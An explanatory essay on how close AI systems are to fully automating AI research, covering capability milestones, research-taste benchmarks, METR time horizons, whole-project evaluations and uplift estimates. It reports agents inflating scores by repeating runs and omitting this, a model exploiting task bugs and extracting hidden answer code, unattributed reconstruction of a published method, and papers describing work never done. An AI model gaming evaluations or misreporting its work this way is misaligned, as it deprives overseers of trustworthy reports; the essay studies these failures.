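Suppose an AI system is twice as good as the best human at nine out of ten research tasks and useless at the tenth. Its average score is 1.8 times the human's, but if every project includes the tenth task, the system can't finish any project alone.

In *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law*, Newman discusses a milder case in which AI is vastly superhuman at 150 research activities, moderately superhuman at 40 more, and about as good as people or worse at the last 10. If those 10 make up at least 1 percent of the work, research can go at most 100 times as fast. Similarly, company Y could go only about 20 times as fast because its people still did 5 percent of the tasks.

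A reply to *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law* points out that a superhuman AI researcher could not have this weakness, because by definition it can do anything the human researchers could have done, and do it better. That is correct, and it makes the milestone harder to reach. AI reaches the milestone only when it acquires the last important skill, so rapid progress on the other skills may not help much in predicting the date.

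Newman accepts that strength in one area can partly make up for weakness in another, for example when AI chooses much better experiments. In a more extreme example from Kokotajlo and Lifland, writing and running experiments takes half of researchers' time, and AI is worse than people at this but far better at choosing which experiments to run. Research could still go more than twice as fast, because fewer experiments would be wasted. But better choices only reduce how often the weak skill is needed, so if AI is useless at something every experiment requires, people must still do it.

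An AI system could match the best human researchers in quality but not in speed or cost. Suppose a top researcher would complete a project in four weeks for $100,000, and an AI system produces equally good work in eight weeks for $1 million. The system falls far short of the April 2025 definition of a superhuman AI researcher, which requires the work to take about a day. The December definition sets no speed, but the system would probably be too expensive to meet its requirement of replacing the whole staff's research judgement with 1 percent of the company's compute.

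Such a system could still be valuable for rare, important decisions. A company planning a three-month frontier training run might pay $1 million for another expert opinion on the design, if it asked early enough. It would not use the system to debug thousands of small experiments.

Greenblatt's *A breakdown of AI capability levels focused on AI R&D* defines top-expert-dominating AI somewhat differently from the AI Futures Project, with explicit limits on speed and cost. The AI must be strictly better than top human experts at virtually all tasks that people can do remotely, at least twice as fast, and no more than five times as expensive. It would have to finish the project above within two weeks for at most $500,000.

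Greenblatt first required AI to be half the price of a human expert, but saw that this condition might fail even once AI could do everything better, because wages would fall and compute prices would rise until neither was much cheaper for employers. One commenter objected that human labour is not obsolete if people can still do some tasks for a fifth of the price. The same commenter noted that AI abilities are very uneven, so by the time AI is only five times as expensive as people at its worst task, it will probably be far better than them at most others.

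### Matching the best researcher without full automation, and the reverse

A company could have AI as good as its best researcher and still depend on its human researchers. It might be able to afford only fifty copies when it needs the work of a thousand researchers, or the copies might all miss the same things.

People can remain useful even when AI agents do research on their own. *An apple picking model for AI R&D*, a post about the economist Tom Cunningham's work, describes agents whose contributions diminish as a company spends more on them. The company would then spend on agents first and on people afterwards. If the agents quickly find nearly all the improvements they can, and people can find a few that the agents cannot, the research is autonomous but still goes further with people.

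Full automation could also come before AI matches the best researcher. Suppose a company replaces its researchers with AI agents, and the value of its average experiment falls by 40 percent because the agents have worse taste. But if the agents catch bugs and stop failed runs early, they might complete 40 percent more useful experiments with the same chips. Progress would then continue at 0.6 × 1.4 = 84 percent of its former rate. The company would pass Cotra's 25 percent test even though none of its agents has the judgement of the best researcher it dismissed.

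Kokotajlo and Lifland similarly expect strengths to offset weaknesses. They think the first superhuman coder might have research taste at about the 25th percentile of the company's researchers, but that its coding would partly make up for this. How much coding can compensate again depends on experiment compute, because an agent that writes code instantly still has to wait for chips to test a bad idea.

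Top-expert-dominating AI is a more demanding milestone than either full automation or matching the best AI researcher. Greenblatt thinks full automation probably comes first, and later regretted leaving it off the original list of capability levels. AI that is better than top experts at virtually everything can also do AI research, at least if cost is no obstacle. But to build it, developers would have to fix every significant weakness AI has compared with people, including poor vision, and AI research may not require this. In the interview, Greenblatt guesses that AI might automate the podcast's video editor at about the time it fully automates AI research, but says this depends heavily on how hard companies work on getting AI to understand video.

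Some jobs also require knowledge that is not written down. Another commenter on Greenblatt's post gave the example of engineers in the supply chain for computing hardware, who know their own operations in such detail that an AI might need a month of their help before it could replace them. If that counts as falling short of a top expert, AI could reach the milestone long after it had surpassed people at the most important work. Greenblatt has since clarified that the comparison should leave out such narrow, job-specific experience. This makes top-expert-dominating AI easier to reach, but an AI with poor vision would still fall short, because a month with the engineers would not fix its vision.

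## The abilities full automation requires

AI research may not require good vision, but it requires much more than writing code. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026), a test of research judgement, divides the work into research taste and implementation (writing and debugging code and running experiments). This division leaves out some abilities a company would soon miss if its people left, such as learning from experience and reporting results truthfully.

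### Beyond writing code

Good experimental taste saves compute. Jaffe and Sherburn say that an AI system has twice an expert's experimental taste if it needs 10 hours on a chip to reach a score that takes the expert 20. Their measure starts from a given problem, so it leaves out the choice of problem, even though well-run experiments on a worthless question also waste compute.

Having a good direction is also different from having a good method. *IdeaTaste* (2026) compared over 90,000 proposals by AI agents with the papers that human researchers went on to publish. The agents fell well short, more because they failed to turn directions into the concrete approaches people pursued than because they missed the directions themselves. But research communities follow fashions, so a proposal that nobody pursued was not necessarily bad.

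Researchers often have to decide what to measure, whereas programmers can often run a test that shows whether their code works. If a company wants its model to give better advice, users may give higher ratings to flattery. Even a clear score can be misleading, because two training runs with the same design differ by chance. Jaffe and Sherburn's strongest human participants measured this variation in their first experiment and later ignored any single-run improvement smaller than it. A leading AI model rarely repeated an experiment to check whether a result was due to chance.

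Long projects add another difficulty. *Automation of AI R&D* (Owen, 2024) describes research as loops within loops. A surprising result starts a smaller investigation, which may turn up a bug that needs its own investigation. The researcher then has to return to the original question or realise that it no longer matters. Clark points out that many research tasks, such as cleaning data and launching experiments, take a person only a few hours, which is within reach of present systems. But the few hundred such tasks in a six-month project depend on one another, so a bad decision in the second week can make the fifth month's work useless.

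Over those six months, a human researcher also learns things that nobody writes down. One of the people Owen interviewed spent much of their time on problems in large computing clusters that a typical research paper would never mention. An AI model doesn't change as it runs, so it has to rely on notes to remember what it learned last month.

If thousands of agents work on a project, some of them must manage the others. Clark notes that AI agents already do this, with some acting as directors or critics and others as engineers. *rTaste* (2026) cites research in which a lead agent directing others in parallel did better on research-style tasks, but the team had to process much more text, which can be expensive. A manager has to stop the agents from all running the same experiment and decide what to believe when their findings conflict.

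Managers, whether human or AI, mostly see reports of the work, so the reports have to be truthful. Owen and Bye found that two AI models repeated nearly identical training runs until they got better scores by chance. One model barely mentioned the repeated runs in its write-up, and the other left them out. Time spent checking work also reduces the time that automation saves. If an agent finishes a person's five-day project overnight but someone needs three days to check it, the company saves only two days of human work. If checking took an hour, one person could supervise dozens of projects a week.

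Under full automation, no person would check the reports, and mistakes could pass from one generation of AI to the next. Clark calculates that if a method for keeping AI systems' behaviour in line with what people want is 99.9 percent accurate in each generation, it would be about 95 percent accurate after 50 generations and about 61 percent after 500. The calculation is probably too pessimistic for ordinary research errors, because later generations would find and fix some of them.

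### From superhuman coder to superhuman researcher

In April 2025, Kokotajlo and Lifland estimated the gap between an AI system that matches the best human coders and one that matches the best human researchers. They measured the gap as the time a company's human researchers would need to close it without help from AI, with staff and chip supply held fixed. The ranges in the table are their 80 percent intervals.

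| Case | Probability | Human-only time | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| No gap | 15% | None | The best AI coder is already a top researcher, or very nearly |
| Missing training tasks, similar cost | 25% | 2 years (1 to 4) | Suitable tasks would teach the missing skills, and running them costs no more than training the coder did |
| Missing training tasks, much higher cost | 30% | About 5 years (2 to 15) | Suitable tasks would teach the skills, but need too much compute until software becomes more efficient |
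| Unsolved scientific problem | 30% | About 5 years (2 to 15) | Existing methods cannot teach the skills, so someone has to invent new ones |

There might be no gap, because people are bad at guessing which skills will be hard to automate. A great engineer and a great scientist may also have similar ways of planning their work and noticing when they are stuck, and differ mainly in what they know.

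If the right training tasks are missing, developers have to build them. Kokotajlo and Lifland suggest having an AI system manage a team of AI coders, predict an experiment's result before it runs, or predict the last six months' breakthroughs using only earlier knowledge. Some of these tasks might need no more compute than coding tasks. Others might need far more because they involve large teams of agents doing work that would take a person years.

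Correct answers for grading such tasks are hard to find. Kokotajlo and Lifland reply that many coding tasks, such as writing clean, secure code that does what a manager had in mind, have the same problem, and that a superhuman coder would already have mastered them. This reply is only partly convincing, because an experienced programmer can judge a piece of code in an afternoon, while finding out whether a research direction was good may take years.

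The gap could also be a scientific problem if present network designs and training methods need too many examples, or can't learn without clear right answers. Kokotajlo and Lifland expect such a barrier to take years to overcome, not decades. Their example is game-playing AI, which by their count took about a decade to progress from AlphaGo, the system that beat leading human players at Go, to EfficientZero. But researchers did overcome that barrier, and looking only at past successes makes any new problem look solvable.

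If there is a gap, their combined estimate is four years of human-only work, with a range of 1.5 to 10. They think a superhuman coder would make research about five times as fast, so four years of work would take less than ten months.

The probabilities are rough judgements that assume the superhuman coder arrives in March 2027. Kokotajlo and Lifland think most barriers that could prevent a superhuman researcher by then would also prevent the coder. Someone who expects AI to master coding mainly because code is easy to check should give the scientific problem more weight.

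The AI Futures Project has since replaced the four cases with a gradual model. In this model, the length of the gap depends on how good AI's taste is when the automated coder arrives, how quickly it improves, and how much automated coding speeds up research. Different parts of taste may arrive at different times. The best model that Jaffe and Sherburn tested was more efficient than their human experts at designing experiments for small, clearly scored problems. This makes it less likely that a deep scientific barrier stands in the way of that skill, but it is weaker evidence about choosing problems.

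### Whether AI research needs radical ideas

Clark argues that AI research is mostly like building with Lego, not like discovering general relativity. Besides scaling systems up and fixing what breaks, researchers spend much of their time running variations of existing experiments, and software can search through those variations automatically. In 2026, Clark did not think AI could yet invent radical new ideas, but he thought it might not need to.

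Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* makes much the same argument, and adds that research would keep accelerating even if AI never acquired good research taste. People would set the directions, and each person could steer far more work than before. This is plausible, but the company would still need people, so its research would not be fully automated.

Jaffe and Sherburn's results give Clark some support. None of the 540 AI submissions they sorted by novelty contained a component that was new to the research literature, but none of the human experts' submissions did either. Of the human submissions, 92 percent tuned a known recipe or combined known components. However, each participant had only 40 hours on a single chip, which is too little to expect an advance as large as the transformer.

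Routine improvements might also run out. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an AI agent to a robot that picks the apples it can reach and leaves the rest. If each big idea makes many small improvements possible, a field without new big ideas could advance on routine work for a while and then slow down, though nobody knows how long that would take.

Public evidence so far doesn't show routine work speeding up. METR's *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) examined seven series of record results for algorithms, including the fastest training of a small language model. In August 2026 it found no clear acceleration in any of them, although discoveries in mathematics and of software vulnerabilities had sped up. If AI research were mostly routine and AI had automated the routine part, one might expect these records to be broken faster. But only two of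 the series included contributions from AI, so people may not have applied much AI to the others.

Other researchers think present systems lack something more basic. In the AI Futures Project's December 2025 update, Kokotajlo named data efficiency and continual learning as the two most plausible limitations. Data efficiency, the ability to learn a lot from few examples, matters because a frontier training run takes months, so a company has few of them to learn from. Kokotajlo suggests that an AI system could make up for poor data efficiency by learning from all its deployed copies. If 10,000 agents each worked for a week, they would collect nearly 200 years of experience. This should help a lot with common problems such as debugging, but it wouldn't give the company more frontier runs.

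Continual learning means learning on the job, as human researchers do. Kokotajlo suggests that very large collections of notes, regular updates to the model, and new training tasks that the company can build quickly could substitute for it. Notes help only if the agent knows what to look up, and a researcher's sense that a run is going wrong may be hard to write down. Regular updates seem closer to how people learn. Kokotajlo thinks much larger versions of present systems could plausibly automate all or nearly all AI research without human-level ability in either area. But he wouldn't be very surprised if AI had covered only a small part of the distance to that level.

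Models have trouble producing original ideas, partly because this ability is hard to train. A PhD student interviewed by Field and colleagues argued that most research ideas are mediocre and a few are extremely valuable, while models tend to learn what is typical. Even experts with decades of experience struggle to recognise the exceptional ideas in advance.

The best reply is that research communities already provide a training signal. *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (2026) used citations to train a model to judge papers, and its judgements carried over to papers from later years and unfamiliar fields. A second model, trained with the first as its judge, proposed ideas that were rated higher than those of other strong models. But citations measure attention, and a high rating doesn't mean an idea will work. *rTaste* describes a study in which AI-generated ideas lost their advantage once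 researchers carried them out. Taste seems trainable to some extent, but it is unclear whether this kind of training leads to better research.

### What researchers said in interviews

For Epoch AI's 2024 study, Owen interviewed eight people. Three worked or had recently worked at large industry laboratories, two worked on open-source projects, two were graduate students and one was at a start-up. They named five obstacles to automation: reliability, open-ended planning, reasoning over long contexts, deep reasoning and novelty. All eight expected automation over the following five years to concentrate on implementation, not on forming hypotheses or analysing results.

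They disagreed about how far automation would go. Two expected AI to help mostly with routine programming, and four expected better assistants but little full automation. The other two predicted that by 2029 agents would run experiments from a researcher's written description. Their prediction looks closest to right, since Anthropic reports that its models can already match or outperform skilled people at running a well-specified experiment.

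Field and colleagues invited 182 researchers to interviews in 2025 and interviewed the 25 who agreed. Seven worked at frontier companies and four had done so before. Nine were academics, three worked elsewhere in industry and two worked at nonprofits. Seventeen described a path from better coding tools to increasingly autonomous research. One company researcher thought a model that was really good at coding would be "almost already very good at ML R&D". This view is close to Kokotajlo and Lifland's no-gap case.

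Fifteen of the 25 participants, both optimists and sceptics, distinguished between having research ideas and carrying them out, and often expected having ideas to be harder. Two of them thought AI could easily produce ideas but would struggle to tell the good ones from the bad. Eleven participants raised compute as a possible limit, and five raised data.

Views differed mainly between companies and universities. Most researchers at frontier companies saw a fairly clear path to automated AI research through gradual improvements. Academics were more divided, and several thought it would take conceptual breakthroughs. Former company researchers also had mixed views.

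Company researchers may know more, because they see new systems earlier and have watched AI overcome supposed barriers before. But people who believe in rapid progress are also more likely to join these companies, which have a financial interest in optimism. Some participants said that academic culture rewards criticism and that talking about an intelligence explosion is professionally risky there. The sample wasn't random, and the interviews took place before much of the recent progress, so the split is better evidence of why people disagree than of who is right.

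### When one missing ability holds back the rest

Suppose a research project succeeds only if an AI system gets six things right. It has a 95 percent chance of getting each of the first five right, but only a 20 percent chance of judging the results correctly. If these chances are independent, about 15 percent of projects succeed. Perfecting the first five would increase the success rate only to 20 percent, while improving judgement to 95 percent would increase it to about 74 percent. Large gains in coding may therefore make little difference to how much an AI system can do alone.

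People can most easily supply a missing ability when agents need it rarely and at predictable times. For example, one person might choose a new research direction each month for a thousand agents. It is much harder for people to supply an ability the agents need every hour, such as noticing that a result looks wrong. Anthropic expects human review to become the bottleneck if AI writes code faster than people can check it.

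Delegation can also weaken the skills people still have to supply. One of Owen's participants argued that researchers doing something entirely new need to write the code themselves, because they then see every decision they will have to reconsider when something goes wrong. A person who only reads the agents' reports may gradually lose the ability to judge them.

A company can sometimes use more compute instead of more people. An agent with half an expert's experimental taste needs twice as much chip time to get the same result, which may be acceptable for small experiments but not for a three-month training run. The agent could also think longer before each experiment. When Jaffe and Sherburn made one model do this, it used its experiment compute an estimated 1.38 times as efficiently, though the uncertainty range included no gain.

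## How AI systems perform on research projects

Evaluators can test AI systems for these abilities by giving them research to do and comparing the results with what people achieve. The results published so far seem to contradict one another. AI agents beat human experts in some tests, but in others they spend thousands of dollars on a project and produce a paper that specialists firmly reject. Much of the difference comes from how open the task is. Tasks range from those where a program scores every attempt and the agent only has to raise the score, to those where the agent receives a question and must work out for itself what would answer it.

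### Tasks with a clear score

*RE-Bench* (Wijk, Lin and colleagues), published by METR in 2024, was one of the first careful comparisons of AI agents and human experts. It gave seven research engineering problems to 61 experts and to agents built on the models of the day. One problem was to speed up chip code. The experts and agents all started with an initial solution, one to six powerful chips and a way to check their score.

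When AI agents and human experts each had two hours per problem, the best agents scored four times as high as the experts. With eight hours the experts were narrowly ahead, and with 32 hours they scored twice as high as the agents. The time could be split across several attempts, with only the best one counted. Each expert attempt lasted eight hours, so the experts' 32-hour score is in effect the best of four experts' results. The agents submitted solutions more than ten times as fast as the experts. Most of the agents' solutions scored close to zero, but a few were very good, and two models wrote faster chip code than any of the nine experts who tried.

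Agents have since overtaken people on several tasks of this kind. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) lists examples, including the NanoGPT speedrun, a contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. PostTrainBench (2026) tests post-training, the later stage in which developers improve a model that has already learned from a large body of text. Agents have a fixed time to make small language models better at answering questions, and a program scores the results. According to a note on the leaderboard, someone had to tell GPT-5.5 to continue each time it stopped before its time ran out.

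OpenAI has tried something similar on a product. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol autonomously post-trained the smaller Luna model*, Sol worked from a brief prompt, found training settings, chose the chips and ran the training script. But running an existing script with well-chosen settings falls far short of inventing a training method.

Anthropic's automated weak-to-strong researcher, from April 2026, comes closer to invention. It worked on the AI safety problem of how to train a strong model with guidance only from a weaker one. The weaker model stands in for people who may one day have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. Several agents worked in parallel and were scored on how well the trained model performed. The agents improved on a human comparison of limited scope, according to Kirgis and colleagues. The project was long and the agents had some freedom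 in how to approach it, but they didn't have to define success.

### Time horizons

Scores on different tests are hard to compare, so METR converts many of them to a common scale. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced the time horizon, which is the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that an AI system completes half the time. METR first times people with relevant expertise on a set of tasks, then runs the AI system on the same tasks and fits a curve to its successes and failures. The curve has the form

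p = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^b)

where p is the chance of success, t is the time the task takes a person, h is the time horizon and b sets how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, p is one half. If h is 16 hours and b is 1, the system completes 80 percent of four-hour tasks and 20 percent of 64-hour tasks. The system's own running time doesn't enter the formula. It might finish a 16-hour task in one hour.

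According to METR's January 2026 update to the measure, the longest time horizon on the original trend doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025, growing a little more than threefold a year. By November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) put the doubling time at about 3.6 months, or roughly tenfold growth a year. The longest time horizon was about an hour in March 2025. Public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, and they usually match or beat the skilled people METR tested on coding and optimisation.

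The same report warns that capabilities are getting harder to measure. Timing people on long tasks is slow and expensive, and METR's January set had measured human times for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, with estimates for the rest. Because there are few long tasks, a handful of successes can change the result a lot. *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (Cotra, Planned Obsolescence, 2026) gives Claude Opus 4.6 a time horizon of about 12 hours, with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. At the current doubling time, progress from the bottom of that range to the top would take about 13 months.

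Cheating adds to the uncertainty. In METR's June 2026 evaluation, GPT-5.6 Sol exploited bugs and broke task rules more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same agent software. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR's estimate for the model depends heavily on how such runs are counted.

| Treatment of runs with cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95 percent interval |
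|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range METR considers reliable |

METR doesn't consider any of these figures a robust measurement. A model that cheats may be unable to do the task honestly, or it may have found an easier way. The usual method assumes the model is unable, so it could understate what the model can do. But when a company wants a research result, there is no hidden answer for the model to steal.

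Evaluators are also running out of hard tasks. In METR's June 2026 evaluation of Claude Mythos 5, the model attempted 38 of METR's hardest software tasks and solved some that no public model METR had previously tested could solve. METR could not use these tasks to set an upper limit on the model's abilities. Evaluators therefore rely increasingly on information from the developer. For METR's September 2026 assessment of Mythos 5.1, the main evidence included scores on 212 benchmarks that Anthropic supplied, a questionnaire and an interview with an employee.

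The newest model in this series is Claude Mythos 5.2. METR (2026) judged it a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers, mostly because it did well on a restricted version of the NanoGPT speedrun. METR was uncertain but thought it unlikely that Mythos 5.2 could fully automate AI research. METR had reached that view by 23 September, before finishing a longer assessment with much more information from inside Anthropic.

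### Judging ideas before testing them

Tests of research taste involve less coding and measure whether AI can tell which experiments and questions are worth pursuing. AI does best at picking experiments for a problem that someone else has chosen. According to *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026), P-Zero Research reported that AI's ability to direct its own experiments had doubled every three months since December 2025 and now exceeded that of human experts. This kind of taste is relatively easy to measure because a program can score the outcome of each experiment.

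Hall and Myers's SnyderBench compares AI proposals with the published work of a leading political scientist. The newest models designed better studies than the published ones but mostly failed to pick better questions. This result may not carry over to AI research, because political economy is very different from training language models, and the published questions had already been through years of selection. Still, many AI researchers expected the same gap between study design and choice of question in their own field.

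In a task much closer to AI research, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, which its staff then scored. The staff considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). This result would be easier to interpret if we knew how many proposals from a capable new employee would have passed. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, although Kinniment and colleagues find that models are improving on tasks that are hard to score.

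A different approach is to ask models to predict which ideas people will prefer. Anthropic built a benchmark of safety research proposals that Claude Opus 4.6 wrote and experienced researchers rated. Anthropic looked for cases where the researchers agreed, since a disputed rating is a poor standard for judging answers. A commenter on *TASTE*, the post that introduced the benchmark, calculated that the raters had spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, and thought that neither the raters nor the models had enough time to form a considered opinion.

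*TastyBench* uses citations instead of human raters. It fits a straight line to each paper's total citations over time and ranks papers by the slope. It then tests whether models can predict which approaches will yield insights or improvements before anyone carries them out. The slope is easy to compute and doesn't depend on one panel's preferences. But a dataset that everyone has to cite would rank above a training method that companies quietly adopted, even if the method did more for AI progress.

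### Whole projects

A system can show good judgement in each of these tests and still fail to finish a project. Kirgis and colleagues point out that the AI Scientist's accepted workshop paper was one of three its developers had submitted. The developers withdrew it, as agreed beforehand. The workshop accepted 70 percent of submissions, so about two of three typical papers would have got in. Another system, Zochi, had a paper accepted at the main conference of a leading language-research association, which is harder to get into, but people helped with the manuscript and the replies to reviewers.

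Peer review is also a noisy measure. In two experiments, NeurIPS, one of the main AI conferences, had two separate committees review the same papers. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and each rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted. A developer who can generate papers cheaply can submit many and announce only the ones that are accepted.

Kirgis and colleagues wanted open questions and graders who knew the subject thoroughly, so they found two teams that had submitted papers to NeurIPS but had not yet made them public. In what they call a shadow evaluation, they gave an AI agent a central question from each paper, without the paper itself, and one or more of the human authors graded its work as they would a conference submission. One project concerned the personas that language models adopt and how far people can control them. The other was to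 build a detector for cases where the data given to a model that works with tables have shifted away from what the model expects.

Both agents used Claude Opus 4.8. Each had six days, $3,000 to pay for the model, separate credits for chips and full internet access. The agents searched the literature, repaired faulty computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. People fixed one bug in the surrounding software, extended the deadline and asked for clearer writing. The papers scored 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

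The agents' first hypotheses resembled the human authors' early ideas, but the agents did worse once those ideas ran into problems. The personas agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after about five hours. The other agent discarded six approaches within fourteen hours, mostly after small experiments, and then argued that no such detector could exist. Viet Nguyen, one of the paper's human authors, called this inference "a huge leap". Both agents left more than half of their model budget unspent.

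Two projects are a very small sample. The graders knew that AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred the approaches they had taken themselves. Some of the organisers disclose that they are known sceptics of imminent runaway self-improvement. But AI reviewers raised many of the same objections as the human graders, so bias is unlikely to explain such low scores. The organisers had asked twelve collaborators for predictions, and their median estimate was a 30 percent chance that the agents would get at least a weak acceptance. Nine of the eleven who answered a question about engineering expected errors that the agents couldn't resolve, which proved too pessimistic.

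In a test called InnovationEval, Owen and Bye asked AI agents to invent a post-training technique that beat a strong existing method. They compared the agents' results with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a recently published technique, developed by humans, in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. The agents, GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5, had not seen the SDPO paper. Each had 3,000 hours of chip time, equivalent to one chip running for about four months, and no internet access.

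On a generous reading, Sol's technique achieved 35 percent of SDPO's gain. But it made training much slower, and Sol had inflated its results by repeating runs. When Owen and Bye compared scores after similar running times and left out the gains from repetition, the figure fell to 15 percent. For example, if the existing method scored 50 and SDPO scored 60, Sol's technique would have scored 51.5. Even that improvement seems to have come from methods that Sol already knew. Fable 5's technique brought no improvement.

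The comparison is demanding because it uses a technique that worked, SDPO, and leaves out the human attempts that led nowhere. If a hundred capable researchers had each received 3,000 hours of chip time, perhaps only a few would have matched SDPO. InnovationEval is therefore a better test of whether an AI matches very good researchers than of whether it matches ordinary ones. It also covers only one technique so far. Kirgis and colleagues note that Anthropic had deliberately limited Fable 5's abilities in frontier AI research, which may have contributed to its poor result.

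Owen and Bye also tried newer models, which had probably seen the SDPO paper in training. GPT-6 Astra achieved the highest score by partly reconstructing SDPO, without mentioning where its method came from. Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO but gave up after several disappointing experiments. In a separate run, Fable 5 had the paper's text but still fell short of the published result. Besides having the right idea, an agent evidently had to recognise that a bad early result might come from its own implementation.

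The largest test of whole projects draws mainly on the natural sciences. For *Into the Unknown*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked scientists, mostly at American national laboratories, to propose unpublished follow-ups to their own papers and list what a good follow-up must contain. All 15 projects could be done on a computer. Nine agents attempted each project, some with eight powerful chips and all without a time limit. None of the 135 resulting papers met every requirement, and 114 failed the integrity checks, for example by describing work that was never done.

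The total failure is partly due to strict grading. A paper with an independent 98 percent chance of meeting each of 50 requirements would meet all of them only about 36 percent of the time. Many requirements concerned records, such as a dated plan, and 128 of the 135 papers had inadequate records. When Lee and colleagues lowered the standard to 90 percent of the requirements, GPT-6 Astra satisfied the scientists' conditions for success in 4 of 15 projects and Claude Opus 5.5 in 3. GPT-6 Astra was also the judge, so its lead should be treated with some caution. Poor record-keeping does not explain all the failures, however, because 83 papers missed the scientific targets.

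### Why the results diverge

A reliable score replaces a large part of a researcher's judgement. If an agent has a 5 percent chance of finding a good solution on each independent attempt, and a program can reliably score the results, 50 attempts give it a 92 percent chance of ending up with a good one. If the agent has to choose among its solutions at random instead, its chance stays at 5 percent however many attempts it makes. The agents in *RE-Bench* benefited from this kind of scoring, because most of their solutions were nearly worthless but the occasional excellent one was easy to identify.

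Kirgis and colleagues tried to supply something similar by giving their agents an AI reviewer. Across about fifteen rounds, the reviewer never accepted a draft, and it raised many of the criticisms that the human experts later made. The agents usually responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims rather than starting again. It isn't clear how useful the reviewer could have been. Both papers were bad, so its rejections don't show whether it would have recognised a good one, and an agent can't choose between two directions if the reviewer rejects both.

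The agents had small budgets compared with the human authors in the shadow evaluations, who spent months on their papers and used far more computing time. But the agents didn't use all they had. In a second attempt at the detector, GPT-5.6 Sol, running in OpenAI's own software, spent its $3,000 in just over two days and left nearly 100 hours unused. Lee and colleagues found no sign that agents did better on projects they spent more time on, so larger budgets might have produced longer papers with the same faults.

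A company could instead spend the money on running a hundred agents on the same question and keep the best result. This works if people can identify the best result without much work. If one paper in a hundred is valuable and a specialist needs a day to check each, finding it takes up to a hundred days of skilled work. False or exaggerated claims add to the work because the specialist also has to inspect the code and records.

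Studies differ on how common such claims are. Kirgis and colleagues found no significant attempt to mislead in their agents' final papers, but all 15 papers that the same model, Claude Opus 4.8, wrote for Lee and colleagues failed the integrity checks. Different definitions may partly explain this. Lee and colleagues failed a paper for any mismatch between its text and its code, whereas Kirgis and colleagues looked for cases where hiding or misrepresenting evidence made the conclusion more compelling. Supervision may matter too. In the shadow evaluations, the lead agent was instructed to check its subagents' work and caught all five cases in which they invented or misrepresented results.

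Lee and colleagues inspected the records of 64 submissions and found that in 58 the agent had accepted weak evidence that its work was complete. Fable 5, for example, planned a set of experiments but omitted four from the program meant to launch them. It then wrote a checker that used the launcher's list instead of the original plan, so the checker reported that all 41 runs were complete and the agent never noticed the missing four. A person could make this mistake, but a colleague who remembered the plan might catch it.

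The newest models passed more of the 15 integrity checks than their predecessors. GPT-6 Astra passed 11, up from 6 for GPT-5.6 Sol, and Claude Opus 5.5 passed 4, up from none for Opus 4.8 and Opus 5. The shadow evaluations used Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol, so their results probably understate what the models of late 2026 can do. How much that matters for automation depends on how often frontier development needs open-ended research. Kirgis and colleagues don't know how much of frontier development consists of raising well-defined scores, which AI agents already do well.

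## How much AI already speeds up research inside companies

An AI system can be useful to a company without finishing whole projects. A researcher who hands over only the debugging may finish much sooner. The usual measure of this help is uplift, the time a project would take without AI divided by the time it takes with AI. If a project would take ten days without AI and takes four with it, the uplift is 2.5.

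People rarely do the same project both with and without AI, so one side of the comparison is usually a guess. AI also makes some work so quick that people do things they would otherwise have skipped. Suppose a researcher uses AI to build an interactive chart in one hour, and building it by hand would take 20. The uplift measured by time is 20. But without AI the researcher would have drawn a rough plot instead, and the interactive chart may be worth only as much as two hours of ordinary work, which makes the uplift measured by value 2. In a survey of 349 technical workers (METR, 2026), the median self-reported speed-up was 3 times, but the reported increase in the value of their work was only 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the measure.

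### From faster coding to faster progress

Coding uplift covers only writing and debugging code. Labour uplift covers everything researchers do, including deciding what to test. Overall uplift is how much faster the company's models improve, which depends on chips as well as people.

Suppose researchers spend 40 percent of their time coding and AI makes them five times as fast at it. In a ten-day project, four days of coding shrink to 0.8 and the other six days stay as they were. The project takes 6.8 days, so the labour uplift is about 1.5. To get from labour to software progress, Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a formula from Greenblatt:

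software progress ∝ (research labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

With research compute unchanged, a labour uplift of 1.5 makes software progress about 1.24 times as fast. If software and training compute each used to contribute half of overall progress, the fivefold gain in coding makes overall progress 1.12 times as fast.

The 40 percent and the equal shares are only illustrations, but the slow steps do occur in practice. Human code review has already become the constraint at Anthropic, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*.

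If AI has doubled the overall rate of progress, it must have sped up researchers by much more than a factor of two. Cotra (2026) estimates by how much in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. If training compute grows at its old rate, software has to improve about 2.5 to 3 times as fast, which she widens to 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty about the doubling and AI's part in it. She assumes that labour and experiment compute matter about equally, so the labour uplift must be the square of the software speedup, or 4 to 9. Faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the uplift has to keep rising to maintain the new pace. After several months, she thinks the necessary uplift may be about 10, meaning that each researcher does ten days' work in a day, which is worth more than having ten times as many researchers.

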